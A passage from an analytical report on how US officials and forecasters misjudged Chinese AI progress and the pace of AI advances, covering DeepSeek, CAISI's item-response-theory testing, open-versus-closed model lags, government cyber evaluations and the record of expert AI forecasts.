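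Much of the evidence about DeepSeek had been public. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* notes that Chinese media had published glowing profiles of the company since 2023, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. Some Pentagon staff reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. Hangzhou was also paying AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards their computing costs, which might have led an analyst of Chinese policy to watch the city's companies.

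V3 was itself a warning, because a month before the shares fell, anyone could download a Chinese model that nearly matched a leading American one of the previous generation. SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into a single score and gave V3 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) thought its own data had pointed to the advance. ASPI's *Could've seen it coming* says that Chinese institutions published 36.5 per cent of the most-cited machine learning research from 2019 to 2023, and American ones 15.4 per cent. But the same data showed China ahead in 57 of 64 technologies, too many for a government to know where to expect a surprise. In natural language processing, the field closest to chatbots, the United States was slightly ahead.

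OpenAI had also told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to Katrina Mulligan, who works there. The Washington Times (2025) presents DeepSeek's progress as a challenge to that assessment. But Raschka calculates that R1 matched a level an American model had reached 130 days earlier, or a little over four months, so OpenAI's estimate was about right if it referred to released models.

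### Who was surprised?

In a podcast, Economy and Zegart (2025), the political scientist Amy Zegart describes attending a meeting at Stanford's AI institute a couple of weeks after the DeepSeek news broke. She found that none of the AI faculty had been surprised, although investors and the CIA had been. She thinks people in Washington had believed the United States was "really far ahead" in language models. Her host, Elizabeth Economy, says people from American AI companies told her in southern California that they had been tracking DeepSeek for a while.

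This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. People asked about a famous event two weeks later may overstate how much they had expected, and experts have reputations to protect. The Cipher Brief says that many leading American developers were surprised. It infers that the intelligence agencies gave no proper warning because senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. But officials also said this about threats they had been warned of and had not taken seriously. The agencies' reports remain classified.

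Predictions written down beforehand would be better evidence. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects several from people concerned about the dangers of AI. One said that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. Another said that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. But the list was compiled by looking for mistakes, so it cannot show how common they were. One person argued in reply that almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before its V3 model, so a correct forecast would have sounded like "some AI lab in China will appear from nowhere".

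Others thought the reaction was mistaken. In the week of the crash, Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, collected comments from fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations. He noted the view that DeepSeek might have used more computing power and money than it admitted. Michael Horowitz thought American companies were still ahead, though their lead might not last long. Zegart partly agrees with the sceptics, since she doesn't regard R1 as a major engineering milestone. She worries more about the people who built it. Her research assistant found information on 201 of the 223 contributors to DeepSeek's first five papers. Of those 201, 98 per cent had significant training in China, and more than half had trained nowhere else.

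Some Americans overrated China at the same time. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation, and one of its commissioners told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. A writer replying to the LessWrong post searched the commission's 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendations, so the report contained no evidence for the commissioner's claim. After R1, the writer still saw no sign that the Chinese government was pursuing AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

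In the same winter, Americans exaggerated the Chinese government's aims and underrated a private Chinese company's abilities. Estimates of Soviet missiles had gone wrong in a similar way, because what a country can build does not show what its leaders want. The sceptics were right that R1 had not overtaken American models, but Zegart was also right that it should not have surprised the government, which could have had V3 tested in December.

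### Estimating progress from chips

The belief that China was far behind was based partly on American export controls, which kept the best chips from Chinese companies. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, so it seemed that these companies' models would fall behind.

After DeepSeek released R1, Rush Doshi, another of the fellows Froman consulted, described two schools of thought. The "downplayers" believed that DeepSeek had a covert supply of advanced chips, and that export controls would matter more as AI needed more compute. The "hypers" believed that DeepSeek had found ways to manage with less compute, or had obtained chips despite the controls, or both. If either school was right, anyone who estimated DeepSeek's progress from the chips it could legally buy would have underestimated it.

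There is good evidence that DeepSeek found ways to use less computing power. Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the Council, singled out two methods. DeepSeek's engineers programmed their chips at a very low level to work around slow data transfer between chips, which would have been unnecessary with Nvidia's latest hardware. They also relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, without people guiding it. Elbaum thought the chip shortage had probably driven some of these gains.

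A simple calculation shows why a chip shortage is a poor guide to a rival's timetable. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, and a rival has only 1/k of the compute the leader used to reach it. If the rival's supply never grows, it has to wait

ln k / ln g years

before it can match the leader's result. The figures below are illustrative.

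| Rival's share of the leader's compute | Wait if needs fall 3-fold a year | Wait if needs fall 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 15 months | 7 months |
| One tenth | 25 months | 12 months |

An analyst who knew exactly how many chips the rival had could still be wrong by a factor of two about how long it would take to catch up, because that also depends on how fast methods improve. The rival will catch up sooner if its chip supply grows or it can learn from the leader's published work.

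According to 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones from the second half of 2025 onwards, given how much more compute their developers had. That does not prove the controls failed, because Horowitz thought such controls only buy time, and nobody can observe how close Chinese companies would have come with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

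CIA analysts in the 1940s made a similar inference when they estimated the Soviet Union's progress toward a bomb from its apparent shortage of uranium. The United States had restricted the supply of uranium then, as it later did with chips, and both times some people assumed the restriction was working. But physics sets a minimum amount of material for a plutonium bomb, whereas developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. A shortage of chips is therefore weaker evidence that a rival is behind than a shortage of uranium was.

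Mistakes about a Chinese model's current abilities can also be corrected faster than mistakes about the Soviet bomb. The CIA could not examine a Soviet bomb before one exploded, so its error lasted for years. Anyone could download R1 and compare it with o1, so a false belief about what DeepSeek had achieved could last only until somebody ran the test. Forecasts are harder to correct, because even after testing R1 in January 2025, predicting what Chinese models could do two years later still required assumptions about chips.

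### How CAISI measures a model

CAISI, the US government's testing body for AI, can measure a Chinese model's performance directly instead of inferring it from chips. It downloads the model's weights, runs the model on its own cloud servers and gives it the same tasks as American models. The results are hard to combine because a model may do well in mathematics and badly in hacking.

CAISI adapted a method from educational testing called item response theory. If some students sit a hard exam and others an easy one, their raw marks are not comparable. The method estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together, by looking for the values that best explain who answered what correctly. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability that model i solves task j is

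p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 per cent chance. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap between their abilities.

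For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds were

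3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5 times as high.

This does not mean that GPT-5.5 solved 12.5 times as many tasks. The difference in success rates depends on how hard the task is.

| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

On easy tasks the two models look almost the same, so a developer can hide a large gap by choosing easy tests. Each score also has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between about 10 and 16.

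### Two months or eight?

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The six-month difference between these estimates is substantial in terms of performance: Opus 4.6 scored 999 on CAISI's scale, 199 points above V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a task were roughly three times as high.

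The two sides had used different tests. CAISI included two held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are not public. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning. A few outside companies may have seen its tasks. The table shows some of CAISI's results.

| Benchmark | Held out? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
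|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | No | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | Yes | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the public tests of mathematics and science but fell well behind on both held-out tests. One explanation is that it saw public questions, or very similar ones, during training. Another is that CAISI's held-out tests are harder or require different skills. V4 Pro did badly on the hacking test even though its tasks are public, which supports the second explanation. The software engineering results give some support to the first, because V4 Pro was 5 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the public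 test and 16 behind on the private one, although those tests involve different kinds of work.

Other researchers have found the same pattern in more tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were roughly eight to ten months behind closed ones on eight private benchmarks, but only four to six months behind on nine public ones. A government that relied on public tests would therefore tend to overrate Chinese models, which is the opposite of Washington's mistake before R1.

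That summer, CAISI found a similar gap between a Chinese company's claims and CAISI's own results. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, said its GLM-5.2 coded at a level roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42 per cent on PortBench, against 61 per cent for Opus 4.8. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

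### Weaknesses of the method

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick ones where V4 Pro did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one public benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. "Eight months" is still a rough figure, for several reasons.

The formula gives each model a single level of ability. But V4 Pro was strong in mathematics and weak in hacking, so its overall score depends on CAISI's decision to weight the five fields equally. That weighting might not suit a defence ministry that cares most about hacking, or a bank that doesn't care about it at all. The formula also assumes that a given advantage in ability has the same effect on the odds for every task. The benchmark totals do not test this directly, because each one mixes easy and hard tasks, which lowers the odds ratio between two models. On the hacking test,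 for example, GPT-5.5's 71 per cent and V4 Pro's 32 per cent give an odds ratio of only about 5.

Some of the tests have become too easy. Both models scored at least 96 per cent on all three mathematics benchmarks, so a fifth of the overall weight came from tests that can barely distinguish between them.

Results also depend on how the tester runs a model. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and computing budget. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the prompt Z.ai recommends, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. It used the recommended prompt for its published results, but a tester who knows a model less well than its developer may miss other such improvements.

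Keeping PortBench private protects it from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking it. DeepSeek has to trust a test written by an agency of a rival government, and so does anyone else who wants to use the result. In May, CAISI said it would publish a detailed description later.

Converting the gap in ability into months adds more uncertainty. CAISI draws one trend line through the American models that beat every earlier American model and another through their Chinese equivalents, then compares the two. The number of months therefore depends on when companies release their models. If an American company delays a finished model by two months, the measured American lead shrinks even though neither country's ability has changed.

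Benchmarks may also understate how good American models are. Lambert thinks closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open models with similar scores. But China has an advantage on price. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. A company may prefer a cheaper model even if it is eight months behind.

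### The gap in 2026

Later estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI range from about two to seven months. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same in practice, since the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but comparing open models with closed ones leaves out any closed Chinese model.

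| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open models since January, overall | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3 when its weights came out, overall | 95 days |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
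| November 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out, overall | 64 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, overall | 93 days |

China's lag when a model is released is fixed, but its lag on a given day grows by one day every day until the next release. The lag therefore grew between November and December even though Kimi K3.1 Pro did not get worse. Someone who checks just before a new Chinese model appears will find a longer, more reassuring lag than someone who checks just after.

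Opinion of Chinese AI swung sharply with model releases in 2026, while its lag behind American AI stayed within a fairly narrow range. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, analysts cited in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) said the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Over the next two months, Chinese companies released no comparable flagship while American companies released several, and people in China began to ask whether their models could still compete. Moonshot then announced K3.1 Pro in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on its general index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Six weeks later, Chinese models were about three months behind American ones.

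China is ahead in open-weight models, which the rest of the world can use for free and build on. The best American one by Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it was released on 1 December, and about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Since the United States leads in closed models, officials could reach opposite conclusions about which country is ahead depending on which kind of model they ask about.

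American models have often led Chinese ones by more in hacking than in general ability. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, gave Kimi K3 two main tests in July. The first was to write programs that exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any program on the target's computer. The testers reported that the best American models achieved this for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

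The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself. The simulation had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a real network could be harder to break into.

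The testers called their assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's weights had not yet come out, and the testers could run only some of their usual tests. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from the browser benchmark alone, so the estimate had a wide margin of error. CAISI's own scores also varied slightly, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21 per cent on that benchmark in one of its July reports and 24 per cent in the other.

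Over a longer period, the gap in hacking ability has narrowed. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3, which improved only through further training of the same base model. The company admits on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". It delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

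In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued in a joint report that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had five months earlier considered too dangerous for general release. But a five-month lag is hardly different from a six-month one, and Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind.

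The committees have a better argument about the word "safely". If a six-month-old model can already do serious damage, a rival can be six months behind and still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. American models could do more, but that doesn't protect someone whose browser is out of date.

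### Does CAISI still publish its results?

In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models. Yet CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and updated the Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August. Either the order did not cover Chinese models or officials made exceptions.

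The next day Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee, complained in a letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, even though the administration's own AI plan had told it to study both and, where appropriate, publish its findings (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked why officials had blocked CAISI from publishing other assessments.

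CAISI's reports support the complaint about censorship. CAISI (2025) reported that answers from an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Its assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such figures. The omission removes evidence about another risk of using Chinese models, though it does not affect estimates of the capability gap.

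By November the US AI safety centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

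The government still assesses Chinese models. According to the House committees' November report, CAISI's parent agency found that Z.ai's newest model was the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. Officials may therefore still have good information. But without CAISI's methods and results, outsiders cannot tell whether a classified estimate is any good, and Congress has to rely more on Chinese companies' claims or on private testers. Security may justify keeping some results secret, since a detailed report on hacking ability could help attackers choose a model, but that argument is hard to extend to mathematics scores.

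### What tests of released models cannot show

Testers can examine only what a company releases. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights. This was a sensible precaution, but a low hacking score for the public version would not show what Moonshot's engineers can do with the version they kept. American companies also have unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best systems could be larger or smaller than any published figure.

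Tests also measure one copy of a model at a time. If two countries had equally good models but one had enough chips to run ten times as many copies, that country would be stronger, because it could search more software for flaws or do more research in the same time. Chinese models can therefore be only slightly less capable than American ones while the United States has a large advantage in compute. Chip controls could be preserving that advantage even if they have done little to widen the gap in test scores. To estimate China's total compute, analysts have to rely on indirect evidence such as chip sales and data centres.

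Military use is harder still to observe. The intelligence firm Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research organisation, mapped 207 Chinese AI data centres. One is an undersea facility off Hainan that supports systems based on DeepSeek's models and can handle 7,000 conversations a second. The Washington Times reports that the facility has connections to the Chinese military. That suggests the armed forces have access to good models. But an armed force can have a technology without adopting it well, as with American drones, and the reported connections don't show whether the models have changed how any Chinese unit plans or fights.

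A benchmark score also cannot show where an ability came from. A model may have gained it through distillation, or training on another model's outputs, which can be much cheaper than developing the same ability independently. The House committees say that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from American models on a large scale, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on those outputs.

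In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) rejects the idea that Chinese models depend on distillation. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its own inventions, including a new training method and changes to the model's architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation.

Neither argument settles the matter. A company can invent a better architecture and still train it on an American model's answers. K3.1 Pro came out three months after K3 and, according to Maier, uses the same base, so Moonshot could have collected useful data before the defences improved, or got around them. But proof that a company copied some outputs would not show how much of its progress depended on them. American observers in the 1930s had real evidence that Japan copied some aircraft, and because of it they dismissed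 the ones Japan had designed itself.

The origin of a Chinese model's abilities hardly matters for judging what it can do today, since a copied ability to break into a network is as dangerous as an original one, but it matters a great deal for forecasting. If Chinese companies depend heavily on the outputs of American models, they will struggle to overtake those models, and better defences against copying should widen the gap. If they don't, the gap could close whatever American companies do. K3.1 Pro is some evidence against heavy dependence, but a model that a Chinese company trains from scratch after the defences are in place will be a better test.

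## How could governments misjudge the pace of AI progress?

To predict what Chinese models will be able to do in two years, a government also has to judge how fast AI as a whole will advance. Policymakers usually ask experts. The experts' record is easier to check than the CIA's on Soviet missiles, because many of their forecasts were public, numerical and testable within a few years.

### Early contests and surveys

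In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI benchmark scores a year ahead. They expected the best model to solve about 13 per cent of MATH, a set of competition problems. It solved 50 per cent, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On a test of recognising deliberately altered images, models did slightly worse than predicted.

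A larger tournament followed in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to events that later happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
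| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. The forecasters did not doubt technology in general. They expected machines to be capturing 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions that could be scored, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the current trend.

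Surveys of AI researchers ask about more distant events, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A survey one year earlier had put the first date 13 years later and the second 48 years later. An official who quotes "the experts' date" is therefore choosing a definition as well as a forecast, and may have to replace both within a year.

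### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people, surveyed at the start of 2025, with the outcomes. Most respondents were fairly junior, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
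| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

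On the five benchmarks, the forecasters were about right twice, too low twice and too high once. Their FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent while the survey was open, and about two-thirds of the forecasters on the final leaderboard answered after that. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. So a forecaster's accuracy on next year's benchmark scores is little help in deciding whether to believe their forecasts for the next decade.

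The experts governments are most likely to consult did worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) recruited 339 leading computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists to make regular forecasts. The table shows some of the panel's median answers.

| Question | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
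| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 14% in 2026, 33% by 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |

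The length of a software task means the time a human expert would need to complete it. The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It is less solid than the others because 33 per cent meant solving five problems out of 15.

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026 AI produced an apparent solution to one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but mathematicians have yet to validate it formally. In November a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An event with a 10 per cent chance happens one time in ten, so this does not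 by itself show that the experts were wrong. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's report on that survey, shows that some gave low answers because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Others wrongly wrote that current AI could not do creative mathematics at all.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress, including his own, and concluded that only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. He thinks the advances they predicted would take six months usually took six to 18 months.

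A tally like Todd's leans towards underestimates, regardless of the forecasters' judgement, because overestimates take longer to come to light. If someone predicts a score of 75 per cent by 2030 and AI scores 94 per cent in 2026, the forecast is already known to be too low. Nobody can show that a 2030 forecast is too high until 2030. This difference in timing affects the tally, but it does not excuse the error in the FrontierMath forecast.

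Some forecasters have already overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

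### Test scores and real effects

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory have been both too low and too high. Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated revenue by almost half. Many expected it to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. In the next round, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. But respondents to the 2025 survey also predicted about three times as much public concern as there was.

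Company leaders have been too optimistic about how soon AI would do people's jobs. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks two predictions for 2025 as wrong: that AI agents would join the workforce and that AI would write 90 per cent of code. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so it cannot show how common such errors are. Most of the forecasters Todd studied correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

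Revenue measures what customers pay, which may be more or less than what they gain. A finance ministry that looked only at revenue could expect an economic transformation years too early, and one that looked only at economic growth could conclude that the technology had stalled.

Forecasts of military effects are the hardest to score. The closest questions in the 2025 survey were about how dangerous OpenAI would rate its own models. Forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise to "high", and it did. But the rating measures how much a model could help someone make a weapon, not whether anyone has made one. Armed forces can also take years to adopt a technology that works, so a defence ministry could judge a rival's models correctly and still expect them to affect the battlefield sooner than they do.

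### Why steady growth looks slow

People are bad at extrapolating exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years and asked for its value five years later. The index nearly triples each year, so the answer is over 20,000. About two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience of things that grow.

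Lammers, Crusius and Gast (*Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth*, 2020) found the same error in March 2020, when Americans judged the spread of the coronavirus as if it added a fixed number of cases each day. Warning people about the mistake did improve their estimates, and it raised support for social distancing. The evidence on whether the bias can be corrected is therefore mixed.

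If a quantity N₀ doubles every d months, after t months it is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and six months later it can complete tasks that take two. One official expects the length to grow by an hour every six months, while another expects it to keep doubling. The last column shows how a test score would change if the odds of solving each task tripled every six months. All the figures are illustrative.

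| Months | Task length, adding an hour each time | Task length, doubling each time | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 5% |
| 6 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 14% |
| 12 | 3 hours | 4 hours | 32% |
| 18 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 59% |
| 24 | 5 hours | 16 hours | 81% |
| 30 | 6 hours | 32 hours | 93% |

After six months, the two officials have seen identical evidence, but after thirty, one official's estimate is too low by a factor of more than five. Progress on the benchmark seems slow, then fast, then stalled, although the model's ability has risen at the same rate throughout. Todd admits that he made a related mistake in early 2025, when he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20 per cent.

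The participants in these experiments were guessing, whereas a government has analysts who can fit a curve, so the bias is more likely to affect the minister who reads their briefing. The bias is also no evidence that a trend will continue. The forecasters who overestimated carbon capture by a factor of up to 60 and the analysts who predicted 500 Soviet missiles both expected rapid growth that never came.

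### How fast an official assumption can age

When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. That autumn, several members of the expert panel cited scores below 10 per cent on Tier 4 as a reason to doubt that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize problem. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Over those 14 months, the odds of solving a problem doubled about every six weeks.

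AI agents have also improved at paid work, but later. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects, such as design or data work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported 2.5 per cent for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two slightly older models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A labour ministry that wrote in late 2025 that agents could complete hardly any freelance projects would have been correct, but a year later that claim would have been badly wrong, even though agents still failed at most of the projects.

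Laws can also contain such assumptions, as the training compute threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 shows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. By his account, barely a year after the law passed, its definition leaves out some of the most capable models in the world.

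### Is progress speeding up?

If AI progress is accelerating, even an analyst who extends the past trend correctly will underestimate its pace. The evidence on whether it is accelerating comes from three kinds of measurement, which give conflicting results.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous leader. That gap equals about four months' progress at the earlier rate. The result was above the trend, but one model is not enough to show that the trend has changed.

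A second measure concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers track how well it predicts text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each actual piece of text)

where N is the number of pieces. Lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, tested on its own unpublished code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2 per cent a year to falling about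 14 per cent.

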